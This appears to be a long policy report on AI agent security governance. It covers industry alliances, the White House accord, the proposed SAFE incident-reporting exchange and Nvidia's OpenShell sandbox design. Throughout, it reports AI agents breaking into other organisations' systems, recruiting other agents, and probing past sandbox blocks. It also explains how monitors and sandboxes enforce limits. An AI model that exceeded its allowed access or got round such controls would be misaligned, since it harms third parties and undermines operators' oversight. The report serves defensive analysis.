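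Policy differences may also explain some absences, at least from the Alliance. Tech Wire Asia (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have argued for tighter controls on some advanced models on safety and national security grounds, whereas Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly supported open development. The Alliance's founding statement warns against blanket restrictions on open models, so a company that wants some restrictions might hesitate to sign it.

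This explains Anthropic's choices well. In late July The Next Web reported that Anthropic had not signed the public letter supporting open-weight models, and two months later the company accepted a place on the Platform's list, where the question of open weights doesn't arise. It explains Google and OpenAI less well, because both signed the letter after some delay. HotHardware adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed the campaign for open models on X before his company signed. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI would sign a letter about open weights but not join an organisation that ships open tools. OpenAI's reported work on OpenShell, an open tool, has since weakened that conclusion.

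A third possible explanation for the gaps in the Platform's list is competition in AI chips, but this is HotHardware's own inference in *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*. Some companies may also feel they already do enough elsewhere, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all helped found CoSAI and fund the Linux Foundation (2026) security grants.

Nvidia's control of the Alliance could also have kept developers out. If it was the main obstacle, at least some of them should have joined after the move to a neutral host. The Stack noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were still outside when the Linux Foundation took over on 2 September, and neither they nor Google were on the member list in late October. This suggests that changing the host was not enough, but the evidence is weak because large companies take time to approve a membership.

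The gap matters because the companies that train the most capable models also run the riskiest tests on them. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam told Muncaster that "the major frontier model developers need to be at the table". Some Alliance members, including Microsoft, Mistral and SpaceXAI, do train large models. But the evidence about July was in OpenAI's records, and membership rules can't require non-members to share theirs.

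### Missing from both lists

At least 15 of the Alliance's 122 listed members have their headquarters outside the United States, including Samsung, SK Telecom and NAVER in South Korea, SAP and Siemens in Germany, Mistral and Thales in France, NTT in Japan, Infosys in India and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Most of the rest are American, and the list has no obvious member from Africa or Latin America.

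Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, is not a member, although the Alliance uses that model as its main example when promoting open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the breach. The Next Web wrote at the launch that the Alliance had not invited Z.ai. The company was still absent in October, as were other Chinese developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, although the computer maker Lenovo is a member. Politics is a likely reason, since the founding statement addresses "the United States and its partners" and Washington was considering limits on Chinese models at the time.

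No university or government agency is on the list. The clearest non-profit members are the Linux Foundation, Mozilla and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. Mozilla campaigns on internet policy, but the list has no other digital-rights or consumer organisation and no trade union. Most members sell software, security services or computing equipment. Capital One, Visa, Uber and a few others can speak as large users of agents, but the list has no hospital or power company. The Platform's partners do include electricity companies such as NextEra Energy, as well as EPRI, a research institute for the power industry.

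A security firm and a hospital patient may disagree about how soon a company should reveal that an agent has copied medical records. Under the current membership, patients would have to rely on public comments or on a member that chose to argue their side. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the July breach, are not members either. Their absence may be an advantage, since they might later have to investigate accidents at member companies.

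## What do members promise to do?

The Alliance's founding statement, published by Nvidia, is mostly an argument for open AI, and its few commitments are loosely worded. The closest it comes to a joint promise is that the Alliance "will work to remediate and disclose vulnerabilities using open technologies". It sets no dates, appoints nobody to check on members and includes no consequences for inaction. *Open Secure AI Alliance*, by noze, a small firm that has long argued for open models, calls the launch "a statement of intent, not a release". It suggests checking after six months, in late January 2027, for the first finished product from more than one member. SAFE has more than one author but is still only a proposal.

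The home page of the Open Secure AI Alliance is a little more specific about what joining involves. Members can contribute tools, models or research, work on shared standards, and help shape guidance for policymakers. They also promise to disclose what they find. An outsider would be much more likely to catch a breach of some of these four kinds of commitment than of others.

### Could anyone tell if a member broke its word?

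Contributions of tools are the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether the code is public. But most of the contributions in the founding statement were things members had already done. Nvidia had released a research harness called NOOA, SpaceXAI had published the code of its Grok Build coding agent, and Hugging Face had offered its file format to another foundation. The clearest exception is SpaceXAI's plan to publish the weights of its Grok models. Publication would be easy to verify, but SpaceXAI gave no date and didn't say which versions it meant, so it might fulfill the plan by releasing an old model.

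Sharing findings is much harder to check, since outsiders can't tell when a company keeps an incident quiet. In July the victim itself detected the break-in. If an agent had probed another company's system and failed to get in, probably only the agent's operator would have known. SAFE would add reporting deadlines but keep the reports confidential, so the public couldn't distinguish a member with no incidents from one that hid them. Elastic, a member that makes search and security software, describes a goal of tools that find and patch flaws as fast as they emerge, which would be easier to measure. The Alliance could show progress on that goal by publishing how long its members take to repair each flaw after discovering it.

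Outsiders can read a published standard, such as one for agent identity, but someone would have to test a member's own agents to find out whether they comply. The Alliance's home page divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model down to the hardware it runs on. These layers would make natural topics for standards, but the page doesn't say which standards members will write or when, so nobody can tell whether one is overdue.

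The founding statement calls on regulators to treat open models, harnesses and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". A member would contradict this by publicly lobbying for a ban on open weights, but not by staying silent. Google, OpenAI and Meta took the same position without joining, by signing the industry letter that Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes. The founding statement also calls on companies and governments to pay for shared datasets, attack simulators and testing tools, but no member pledges a sum in it.

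### The argument over open models

Nvidia and the founding statement accept that the world needs closed models as well as open ones. The statement argues that defenders must be able to inspect an AI system, adapt it and run it on their own machines, because a provider's filters may refuse a request in the middle of an attack. It also says that if a few closed providers supply most defensive AI, everyone depends on the same few points of failure. Akamai, a member that protects websites and networks, argues that defenders can't wait for a closed platform's permission "when seconds count". Hugging Face's experience supports the complaint about refusals, but its analysis of the log took hours, not seconds.

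The main objection is still Gene Moody's, that a skilled user can remove the safety controls from a downloaded model. Thousands of such models already exist, he told Muncaster. The founding statement proposes to pair openness with strong safeguards, rules against misuse, rigorous evaluation and quick repairs. Moody's objection seriously weakens the proposal for safeguards, because a person who downloads a model to misuse it also controls its safeguards. Rules against misuse can still deter people the police can identify, and evaluation can reveal a dangerous ability before release. After release, the developer can't take the model back or impose strict controls on copies on strangers' computers, as OpenAI could with its own agents after the July breach.

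Moody's observation also partly supports Nvidia's position. If thousands of open models are already in circulation, a new restriction can't recall them and would mainly constrain people who obey it. The remaining dispute is whether releasing the next, more capable generation would help attackers more than defenders. The evidence from July is mixed. The attacking agents ran on closed models, which supports Nvidia's point that the danger isn't unique to open ones. But OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for those agents, and any sufficiently skilled user could do the same with an open model.

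Nvidia opposes only "blanket restrictions", which leaves room for narrower ones, such as holding a model back until outsiders have tested how well it can hack. The founding statement doesn't specify which limits would be acceptable. In July, Washington was weighing a ban on Chinese open models, which Engadget notes were gaining popularity because they cost less to use. Banning models by country of origin would have been cruder, because it would have covered harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and it could have denied Hugging Face the model it used that month. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in opposing restrictions, since companies that run downloaded models need chips and Nvidia is the largest seller. That interest is a reason to check its claims carefully, but it doesn't refute them.

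Kevin Kirkwood's call for liability rules would apply even if everyone agreed about open weights. He told Muncaster that better governance would keep defensive tools from becoming part of the problem. Some of the Alliance's tools actively search for weaknesses. Microsoft's MDASH, for example, directs a group of agents to find software bugs and prove that an attacker could exploit them. If a hospital ran such a tool and it strayed into a supplier's network, the supplier could blame the hospital, the tool's author or the developer of the model inside it. Open-source licences usually disclaim the author's liability, so the question of who is responsible is likely to come up more often as companies share these tools more freely.

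### Other groups' pledges

CoSAI is more specific than the Alliance about what it will produce. One workstream is writing a classification of AI security risks and controls, with a checklist and a scorecard for companies to assess their readiness. Another is preparing a framework to help defenders decide what to invest in. Anyone can check CoSAI's public repositories to see whether these exist. The Frontier Model Forum's founding announcement of July 2023 was broader, listing safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and researchers, and using AI on social problems. Like the Alliance, both bodies mainly promise work that others can use and say little about how their members will run their own systems.

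The White House Accord on Super Intelligence concerns the signatories' own conduct. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Of the six companies, only Nvidia and SpaceXAI are in the Alliance. Microsoft and Mistral, Alliance members that train large models, didn't sign.

The accord fits on a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It commits each company to four layers of control:

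- The company monitors its models during training and use, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
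- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The promise about hacking covers almost exactly what went wrong in July, and it applies to training as well as released products. The audit is the weak point. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two favourable reports may rest on tests of very different difficulty. Under the four layers, the reports also go to the company's board but need not be published.

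The companies and the administration met again on 3 December and set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027. The White House said only that companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which still described the accord as nonbinding.

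| Body | Promise | Deadline | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Alliance | Contribute open tools, disclose flaws, work on standards, argue for open models | None in the founding statement | Nobody named, though anyone can inspect public code | None stated |
| CoSAI | Guidance on supply chains, defence, risk governance and agent design | None on its overview page | Anyone can read the guidance; no stated check on sponsors' own systems | None stated |
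| Frontier Model Forum | Safety research, best practices, shared knowledge, socially useful applications | No fixed date in its founding aims | Nobody named | None stated |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor that each company hires, and its own board committee | None; Trump calls it "morally binding" |

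The last column may understate the risk to a company that breaks its promises. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) confirms that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, but also reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several leading AI companies. If a company claimed to have an external auditor but had never hired one, the FTC might treat the claim as deceptive. Nobody has tested this idea on the accord. It would be harder to apply to the Alliance's founding statement, which doesn't clearly promise specific actions.

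The accord's signatories also concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In its founding statement, the Alliance advises lawmakers mostly on what not to restrict and what to fund.

### What the Alliance leaves out

No Alliance member promises to stop developing or testing a model that escapes its controls. Such a promise would mean little for Visa or Adobe, which don't train the most advanced models, but it would matter for Microsoft, Mistral and SpaceXAI. The accord also doesn't require a halt. Its signatories must fix the problems an auditor finds, but they may keep training in the meantime.

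Outside audits would suit a far wider range of members. Any company that runs agents could let an independent team try to break out of its sandboxes, and publish the result. Nvidia accepted an external auditor when it signed the accord, so it evidently doesn't object to outside audits in principle. The Alliance could ask its members to do the same, perhaps starting with those whose agents can reach other companies' systems. This would be a more useful condition of membership than agreement with the founding statement, though the Alliance would probably have fewer members as a result.

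Neither document requires the operator of a stray agent to compensate a victim for the work the agent causes. American courts may settle whether operators must pay before the industry does. Baker Botts reports that a White House task force, with the FTC's chairman as a vice chair, is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

### Whether to slow down

The Alliance's founding statement doesn't cover how fast companies should develop AI, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants development to proceed "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. He also says speed doesn't justify releasing unsafe products, as Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports. In The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang — AI Safety and Development Must Accelerate Together* (2026), he rejects the idea that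 safety requires a slowdown. In effect, he treats safety as an engineering problem that companies solve by building better controls alongside better models.

Huang accepts some limits. In *'Don't ship the product'*, Dina (2026) reports that Huang thinks a lab that can't control its models shouldn't release them, and that he supports auditors. In August he had gone further and said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September he was telling CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Dina (2026) points out this shift in emphasis in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. The two remarks don't strictly contradict each other, because a lab can lose control of its agents without endangering the world.

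Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the most advanced models to improve more slowly so that oversight can keep up. He argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI moves much faster than political institutions. In four years, he writes, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on pace, and global cooperation. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment.

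Both men have money at stake. A slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, and new rules might protect Anthropic from smaller rivals. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned about companies that use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat", though Baker Botts doesn't report that he singled out Anthropic.

The July breach does not fully support either view. Huang's rule about releases would not have prevented it, because the harm happened during testing, mostly through a research model that wasn't meant for release. His August advice to pace development would have been more relevant, but the direct causes were a flaw in a software service and exposed credentials, which engineers can fix whatever the pace of development. Amodei's case looks stronger on the warnings that OpenAI missed in the weeks before the attack, because more time between tests might have led someone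 to ask what the agents were doing.

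## How would the proposed incident exchange work?

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the Alliance's draft scheme for confidential incident reports. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have a duty to report. SAFE would therefore combine two practices that the Frontier Model Forum (2026) treats separately: information sharing, which can be informal and depends on what the parties find useful, and incident reporting, which is a formal notification.

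### What members would report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three kinds of reportable incident in the draft of 4 August 2026: an AI system accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so. The Hugging Face breach would have qualified on the first two grounds. The third doesn't require a successful break-in, so it gives operators a reason to stop a suspicious agent at once.

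The draft also states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A member would have to report an incident even if its agent had mistaken a real server for part of a simulation. This seems right, because the server's owner suffers the same harm either way, and it is hard to establish afterwards whether the agent made that mistake.

Members would also report certain near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused real-world harm but didn't, and notes that AI incidents had no common definition as of July 2025. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, he says that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the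 news, although other companies with similar agents need to know about it.

Krell also thinks the usual procedure for software flaws doesn't suit agents. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maker issues a patch, and the flaw gets an identifier that anyone can look up. An agent that discovers and uses access it shouldn't have had may leave nothing to patch. The July breach only partly fits this. The flaw in OpenAI's package service was an ordinary, fixable bug, but no patch addresses agents recruiting one another for help with impossible tasks.

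The number of reports would depend on which near misses count. If an agent ran into a forbidden file or website in one in a thousand of Uber's 200,000 daily sessions, Uber would have 200 possible near misses a day, nearly all of them harmless. SAFE could limit reports to cases where an agent tried to get around a restriction after the sandbox had blocked it. That would exclude most accidents of routine work and keep the behaviour that worries security staff.

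Brandon James Allen, head of cyber defence at the security firm Mitiga, argues in the firm's *SAFE Explained* that the scope should extend beyond harm to third parties, because most AI activity happens inside a company's own systems. He adds that sometimes the incident is an action the AI failed to take. If an agent wiped the database of the company using it, the incident might not be reportable under the three grounds, though other companies would want to know about it. But companies are probably more reluctant to report failures that no outsider has noticed, so a wider duty would also be easier to evade.

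The draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers to take part. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation intends the same process to apply to open and proprietary AI systems.

### From evidence to shared lessons

After an incident, members would have to preserve the agent's prompts, its tool calls, a step-by-step trace of its work, and its identities, permissions and credentials. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) counts nine categories of evidence, including records of when a person approved an action. If a coding agent deleted a customer database, the trace would show the command it ran, the permissions would show whether it was allowed to run that command, and the approval record would show whether an employee agreed.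 The company would need to protect its passwords better if the agent had used a stolen one, or improve its approval process if an employee had approved the deletion without reading the request.

Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the harness is the agent's flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. Many companies may find that their harnesses have recorded too little. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of Mitiga, suggests that security chiefs imagine an agent went rogue yesterday and ask how much of the evidence on SAFE's list they could produce. He thinks they would spend the next year or two working on whatever is missing.

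TinyFish argues that the evidence list in effect determines which incidents exist, since an event without the listed records may go unnoticed. This is slightly overstated, because a victim can notice a break-in without seeing the attacker's logs, as Hugging Face did. The concern is fair for near misses, which have no victim to report them. A company that keeps poor logs would have little to report, even if it hid nothing, and could look safer than a careful one.

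It is less clear who would analyse the reports. According to SiliconANGLE, the Alliance itself would analyse them and notify the parties affected. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance, with no single vendor or part of the industry controlling the findings, but in its announcement it doesn't name the analysts or say who would pay them. The reviews would cover models, safeguards, tools, monitoring, the people in charge and the supply chain, so they would take considerable skill and time. The July breach alone produced more records than investigators from METR and Redwood Research could read themselves.

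Storing full logs at the exchange would also be risky, because they would show how agents had broken into many different companies and might contain working passwords. Members could reduce this risk by keeping the raw logs themselves and replacing all passwords before sending in extracts.

SAFE would use its analysis to recommend security controls and, where appropriate, publish material that other companies could use directly. For this material, the Linux Foundation lists reusable tests, attack-detection rules, reference configurations, incident-response guidance and machine-readable policies. After July, for instance, SAFE might have published a test of whether agents in separate sandboxes can pass messages through a shared service. Other companies could run that test without learning whose agents had prompted it.

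The proposal makes publication of some findings subject to safety. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations development official, asks whether that means the safety of the company whose system failed or of the users still exposed to the same failure. He wants individual reports to remain confidential and lessons to be public by default, with narrow exceptions that expire. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but it wouldn't decide alone what to release. His rule would serve SAFE's purpose well, because many companies that run agents will never join the Alliance and would otherwise repeat mistakes its members already understand.

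### The deadlines in two real cases

Under the draft, members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they would tell customers within 72 hours about a "credible" exposure of data. They would send SAFE a first confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days and provide an update on repairs within 90 days. The 30-day deadline has a large exception, since it is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints".

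Neither Axios nor Cybersecurity Dive reports which event starts each clock, and existing rules differ on this. European data-protection law gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives listed companies four business days after they decide that an incident is material, meaning important to investors, and they can investigate for weeks before deciding.

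On the most natural reading of SAFE, the clocks start at discovery. The table applies this reading to two incidents involving OpenAI, which isn't an Alliance member and had no duty under the draft. For the Hugging Face breach, the clock starts on Monday 20 July 2026, when OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials. The other incident concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The table uses 31 August because it is the latest possible date of discovery and so the most generous to OpenAI.

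| Step | Time allowed | Hugging Face, from 20 July | Medicare, from 31 August at the latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | No fixed date | No fixed date |
| Tell customers about exposed data | 72 hours | 23 July | 3 September |
| Confidential report to SAFE | Four business days | 24 July | 4 September |
| Preliminary public report | 30 days | 19 August | 30 September |
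| Update on repairs | 90 days | 18 October | 29 November |

OpenAI would have mostly met SAFE's requirements in the Hugging Face case. It contacted the victim on the day of the discovery and announced its part in the breach a day later. Its technical report came out on 26 August, a week after the 30-day deadline, but SAFE requires only a preliminary report by then. OpenAI could therefore argue that its July announcement was enough, or that the continuing investigation justified the delay.

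If OpenAI's monitoring alert of 27 June had counted as the discovery of a near miss, a confidential report would have been due on 2 July, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face began. An outside analyst might have asked why the test was still running. OpenAI's staff had already considered that question and reached the wrong answer, so a second opinion could have helped if somebody at SAFE had read the report within those nine days.

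The Medicare case looks worse for OpenAI. At least ten days, and perhaps as many as 40, passed between the discovery and the notice to the Australian government. The confidential report to SAFE would have been due at least six days before the Australians heard anything. The 72-hour rule might not have helped the Australians, because people insured by Medicare are not necessarily OpenAI customers. The deadline that mattered to the Australian government was "as soon as possible", the vaguest of the five, and a company can claim it needed more time to be sure. SAFE would protect victims better with a fixed outer limit, such as 72 hours from the first credible sign, even if the first notice contained little detail.

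The case also shows why the four-day and 30-day periods can't sensibly start with the event itself. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* dates the breach of the Australian health portal to June, so both periods would have ended before OpenAI learned of it in August. But starting them at discovery would give companies a reason not to look. They could instead start when a company has enough information to suspect an incident, whether or not anyone has read the alert. The draft already relies on the operator's suspicion in its rule about agents that continue to probe a live system.

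### What protects a pilot who reports

The Alliance presents SAFE as a version of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Since the 1970s, NASA has collected reports of near misses and small errors from pilots and air traffic controllers, roughly 2 million of them according to Mitiga. Accascina once filed a report after flying into the corner of a restricted area. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and he thought he had clearance. The error had no consequences, but the same misunderstanding could have killed people on a busier day.

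He reported it because it was safe for him to do so. The report went to NASA, which can't punish pilots, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA removes the reporter's name before anyone else sees the report and sends back proof of filing. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA waives the penalty. TinyFish compared the two schemes and found neither an independent recipient nor protection from penalties in SAFE, where removing identities is still only a design principle. The Linux Foundation has promised independent governance, which might eventually provide a recipient that reporters trust, but a body run by member companies would still be closer to an airline association than to NASA.

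Accascina makes the related criticism that the proposal gives no role to an international public institution. He suggests that bodies such as the OECD, which already monitors AI incidents, could help define categories and distribute anonymous lessons without seeing confidential reports. He also wants SAFE's pilot phase to include a variety of companies and countries from the start. As a warning, he cites the internet's system of names and addresses, where private coordination began in 1998 but didn't gain international legitimacy until 2016. This example suggests that early members will set habits that later members find hard to change, but it doesn't show that SAFE would fail without public institutions, because the internet worked throughout those years.

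The comparison with aviation is also looser than the Alliance's announcements suggest. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a system for analysing flight accidents, and Boitano connected it with flight recorders. But the protection for pilots excludes accidents, along with crimes and deliberate violations. A separate US government agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can demand the flight recorder without the airline's consent. SAFE would handle both small errors and serious accidents without NASA's protections or the Board's powers.

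Justin Philip Flores, who commented on Accascina's article, doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer in which agents escaped. He adds that air traffic controllers can see a stray aircraft even if nobody reports it, whereas the public learned about the recent AI incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them. He overstates this a little, since Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI came forward. Accascina acknowledged that the objection was strong but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record, which does not exist now.

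Immunity for AI companies could be much narrower than Flores fears. If lawmakers copied the limits of the aviation scheme, the protection would cover accidental near misses that a company reported promptly. It would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could still sue. The protection would encourage the reports that Krell considers the most valuable, which outsiders can get in almost no other way.

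SAFE would still rely mostly on reports from organisations, whereas an ASRS report usually comes from the individual who made or saw the mistake. An engineer who thinks a test should stop may disagree with the manager who decides what to report. SAFE could also accept confidential reports from individual employees, but it would then have to protect them from their employers as well as from regulators.

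### Liability for what a report reveals

TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". If an agent damaged a hospital's systems, the hospital could sue the operator and demand the logs that SAFE requires operators to keep. TinyFish concludes that companies will sensibly stay quiet until someone solves this problem.

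The risk is real, but it depends on the type of record. An American company that expects a lawsuit already has to preserve relevant evidence, so after a serious breach SAFE's list would add few logs that a court couldn't get anyway. A frank written analysis of what went wrong would be new evidence, and it would be useful to a plaintiff. Near misses seldom lead to lawsuits because nobody has suffered a loss. But after a later accident, a file of earlier near misses could be very damaging because it would show that the company knew about the danger.

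Parnes thinks SAFE can work only as a learning scheme led by engineers. He says disclosure rules push companies to share the minimum, and gives the US four-day rule for listed companies as an example. SAFE's terms only partly fit his description, because they also set a four-day deadline and call for a public report within a month. Most companies would have a lawyer check what they share at both stages. The Alliance could separate disclosure from learning, with a short factual notice for victims and the public and a later technical analysis under stronger confidentiality.

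Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people want to share. Security teams have long exchanged information about attackers, but it is more awkward to tell rivals about their own company's failures.

### Antitrust law and the cyber-sharing exemption

Many SAFE members would compete with one another, and agreements between competitors can raise antitrust concerns. Sharing a report on how an agent escaped its sandbox is fairly safe because the report concerns a past technical failure. The risk grows if members also discuss release dates or prices at the same meeting, or agree to delay their products. Recommending a control could also create antitrust risk if the control shut out a rival's product without a good security reason.

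Uncertainty about the law may deter companies from cooperating more than the law itself does. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers don't find the law clear enough to let technical staff contact their counterparts at other companies about security, and that start-ups have even less money for legal reviews. Lawfare similarly argues that the mere impression that enforcers might act can stop cautious companies from cooperating. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called for government action on this. They have an interest in looser rules, but the complaint is plausible because lawyers who forbid such contact are rarely blamed when an accident follows.

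The American authorities have made the uncertainty worse. In the last weeks of the previous administration, they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group. In February 2026, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on new guidance, ProMarket reports. The Institute responded in May by asking for safe harbours, meaning clear categories of cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity that the authorities would promise not to challenge. SAFE would benefit from one that covered incident reports and the controls that follow from them. It shouldn't cover agreements about prices or customers, which are unrelated to stopping stray agents.

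An antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information already exists and could serve as a model for AI, according to Lawfare. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, private companies may exchange signs of an attack and defensive measures for security purposes, and the Act protects them from lawsuits over the sharing itself. The internet address of an attacking server would clearly qualify. A complete record of how a company supervised its own agent probably goes beyond what Congress intended. The Act also doesn't protect an operator from lawsuits by victims of a break-in.

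The exemption is also temporary. Congress let the Act lapse at the end of September 2025, then revived it in November for less than three months. A reporting scheme needs more stable protection, because otherwise a company would have to check that the Act was in force each time it sent a report.

ProMarket also mentions plans for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which companies in critical industries would exchange information about threats to AI security. Its work could overlap with SAFE's, and a company might have to report the same attack to both.

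### Compulsory reporting and the state of the draft

SAFE would operate alongside laws that already require some incident reports. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to METR. The European Union's AI Act also requires such developers to report certain incidents. The Linux Foundation says SAFE would respect existing legal duties, so a confidential report to the exchange wouldn't replace the reports that either law requires.

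A legal duty to report hasn't guaranteed reports. The Institute for Law & AI says that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian breach. The Institute thinks part of the reason may be uncertainty about the scope of the European duty, because that duty depends on a single definition. SAFE's draft is clearer, because an engineer can decide fairly quickly whether an agent entered someone else's system without authorisation. Lawmakers could borrow that wording even if the exchange never opens.

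SAFE remains a proposal. On 2 September the Open Secure AI Alliance still listed it on its home page as a request for comments, and the Alliance does not appear to have published a revised text or announced its adoption since. In August, Cybersecurity Dive questioned how much support SAFE would attract while OpenAI and Anthropic remained outside the Alliance. The Alliance could begin without them by running a small pilot in which members that already keep detailed logs, such as Uber, share near misses.

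## How does an open-source agent sandbox work?

OpenShell, the open-source part of Nvidia's Platform, runs an agent inside a sandbox and checks each connection the agent tries to make. In mid-2026 Nvidia called it alpha software, meant for one developer in one environment. By late November OpenShell had reached version 0.1.7, and Nvidia was presenting it as a runtime for fleets of agents. The design changed a good deal in between, so older descriptions may no longer be accurate.

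### Why the limits are outside the agent

A coding agent instructed never to contact unknown servers will usually comply, but the instruction is just text in the model's input, and a web page or bug report it reads later may contradict it. The harness can enforce the rule more reliably because it is ordinary software that can refuse a tool call whatever the model writes. But coding agents also write and run their own programs, and once the harness lets an agent start a Python script, the script can open connections without going through the harness.

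OpenShell puts its limits underneath both, so they apply to every program in the sandbox. According to Nvidia, the controls stay in place when an agent runs code it has generated or starts other programs. They also don't depend on any one harness, so a company that uses Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot can apply the same kind of policy to all three.

Nvidia claims that model output cannot influence enforcement. This is true of the check itself, which compares addresses and program files and doesn't use the agent's reasons. But an agent can ask for wider permissions and explain why it needs them, so its output can still influence the person who decides whether to grant them.

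### Gateway, supervisor and sandbox

The sandbox contains the agent, its working files and the programs it uses. Each sandbox has its own supervisor, which checks the agent's network requests. A central service, the gateway, creates sandboxes, stores their policies and sends policy changes to the supervisors. One gateway can manage many sandboxes, so a bank with 500 coding agents could set their policies from one place.

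OpenShell's supervisor, the program that enforces an agent's network rules, moved out of the sandbox during 2026. In May, Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works* described a supervisor inside every sandbox that started the agent as a restricted process. Under that design, an agent that broke its restrictions would have been in the same container as the supervisor. In the November version of Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the supervisor is outside the sandbox, and a separate runtime beside the agent applies the local limits. An agent in a Docker container now has no network connection, only a private channel to the supervisor.

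The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limits on files and programs. OpenShell uses a kernel feature called Landlock to restrict which files the agent can open. By default, the agent can write only to its working directory and a folder for temporary files. It can read the system's main folders, but it can't open folders that the policy doesn't list. Another kernel feature, seccomp, blocks operations that a coding agent rarely needs but an attacker might use, such as reading another program's memory. The agent also runs without administrator rights.

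OpenShell sets these limits when it creates the sandbox, so an operator can change them only by destroying the sandbox and creating a new one. Network rules and credentials can change while the agent works. This division is sensible because a task often turns out to need another website but seldom needs administrator rights.

By default, if the kernel can't apply some of the operator's own file rules, OpenShell may skip them, log a serious warning and start the agent anyway. The stricter `hard_requirement` setting prevents the agent from starting in that situation. OpenShell's built-in minimum file restrictions apply under either setting.

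### One request from start to finish

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a Python program and finds that a package is missing. It runs pip, Python's usual installer, which tries to contact pypi.org, the public package index. The operator has so far allowed the agent to reach only the server that runs its model.

1. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, so its runtime passes pip's connection request to the supervisor.
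2. The supervisor identifies the program that made the request and compares the host, port and program with the policy.
3. No rule matches, so the supervisor blocks the connection and logs the refusal. Pip reports an error.
4. The blocked request appears in the operator's terminal window.
5. If the operator approves it, the gateway saves a new version of the policy and the supervisor loads it without restarting the sandbox.
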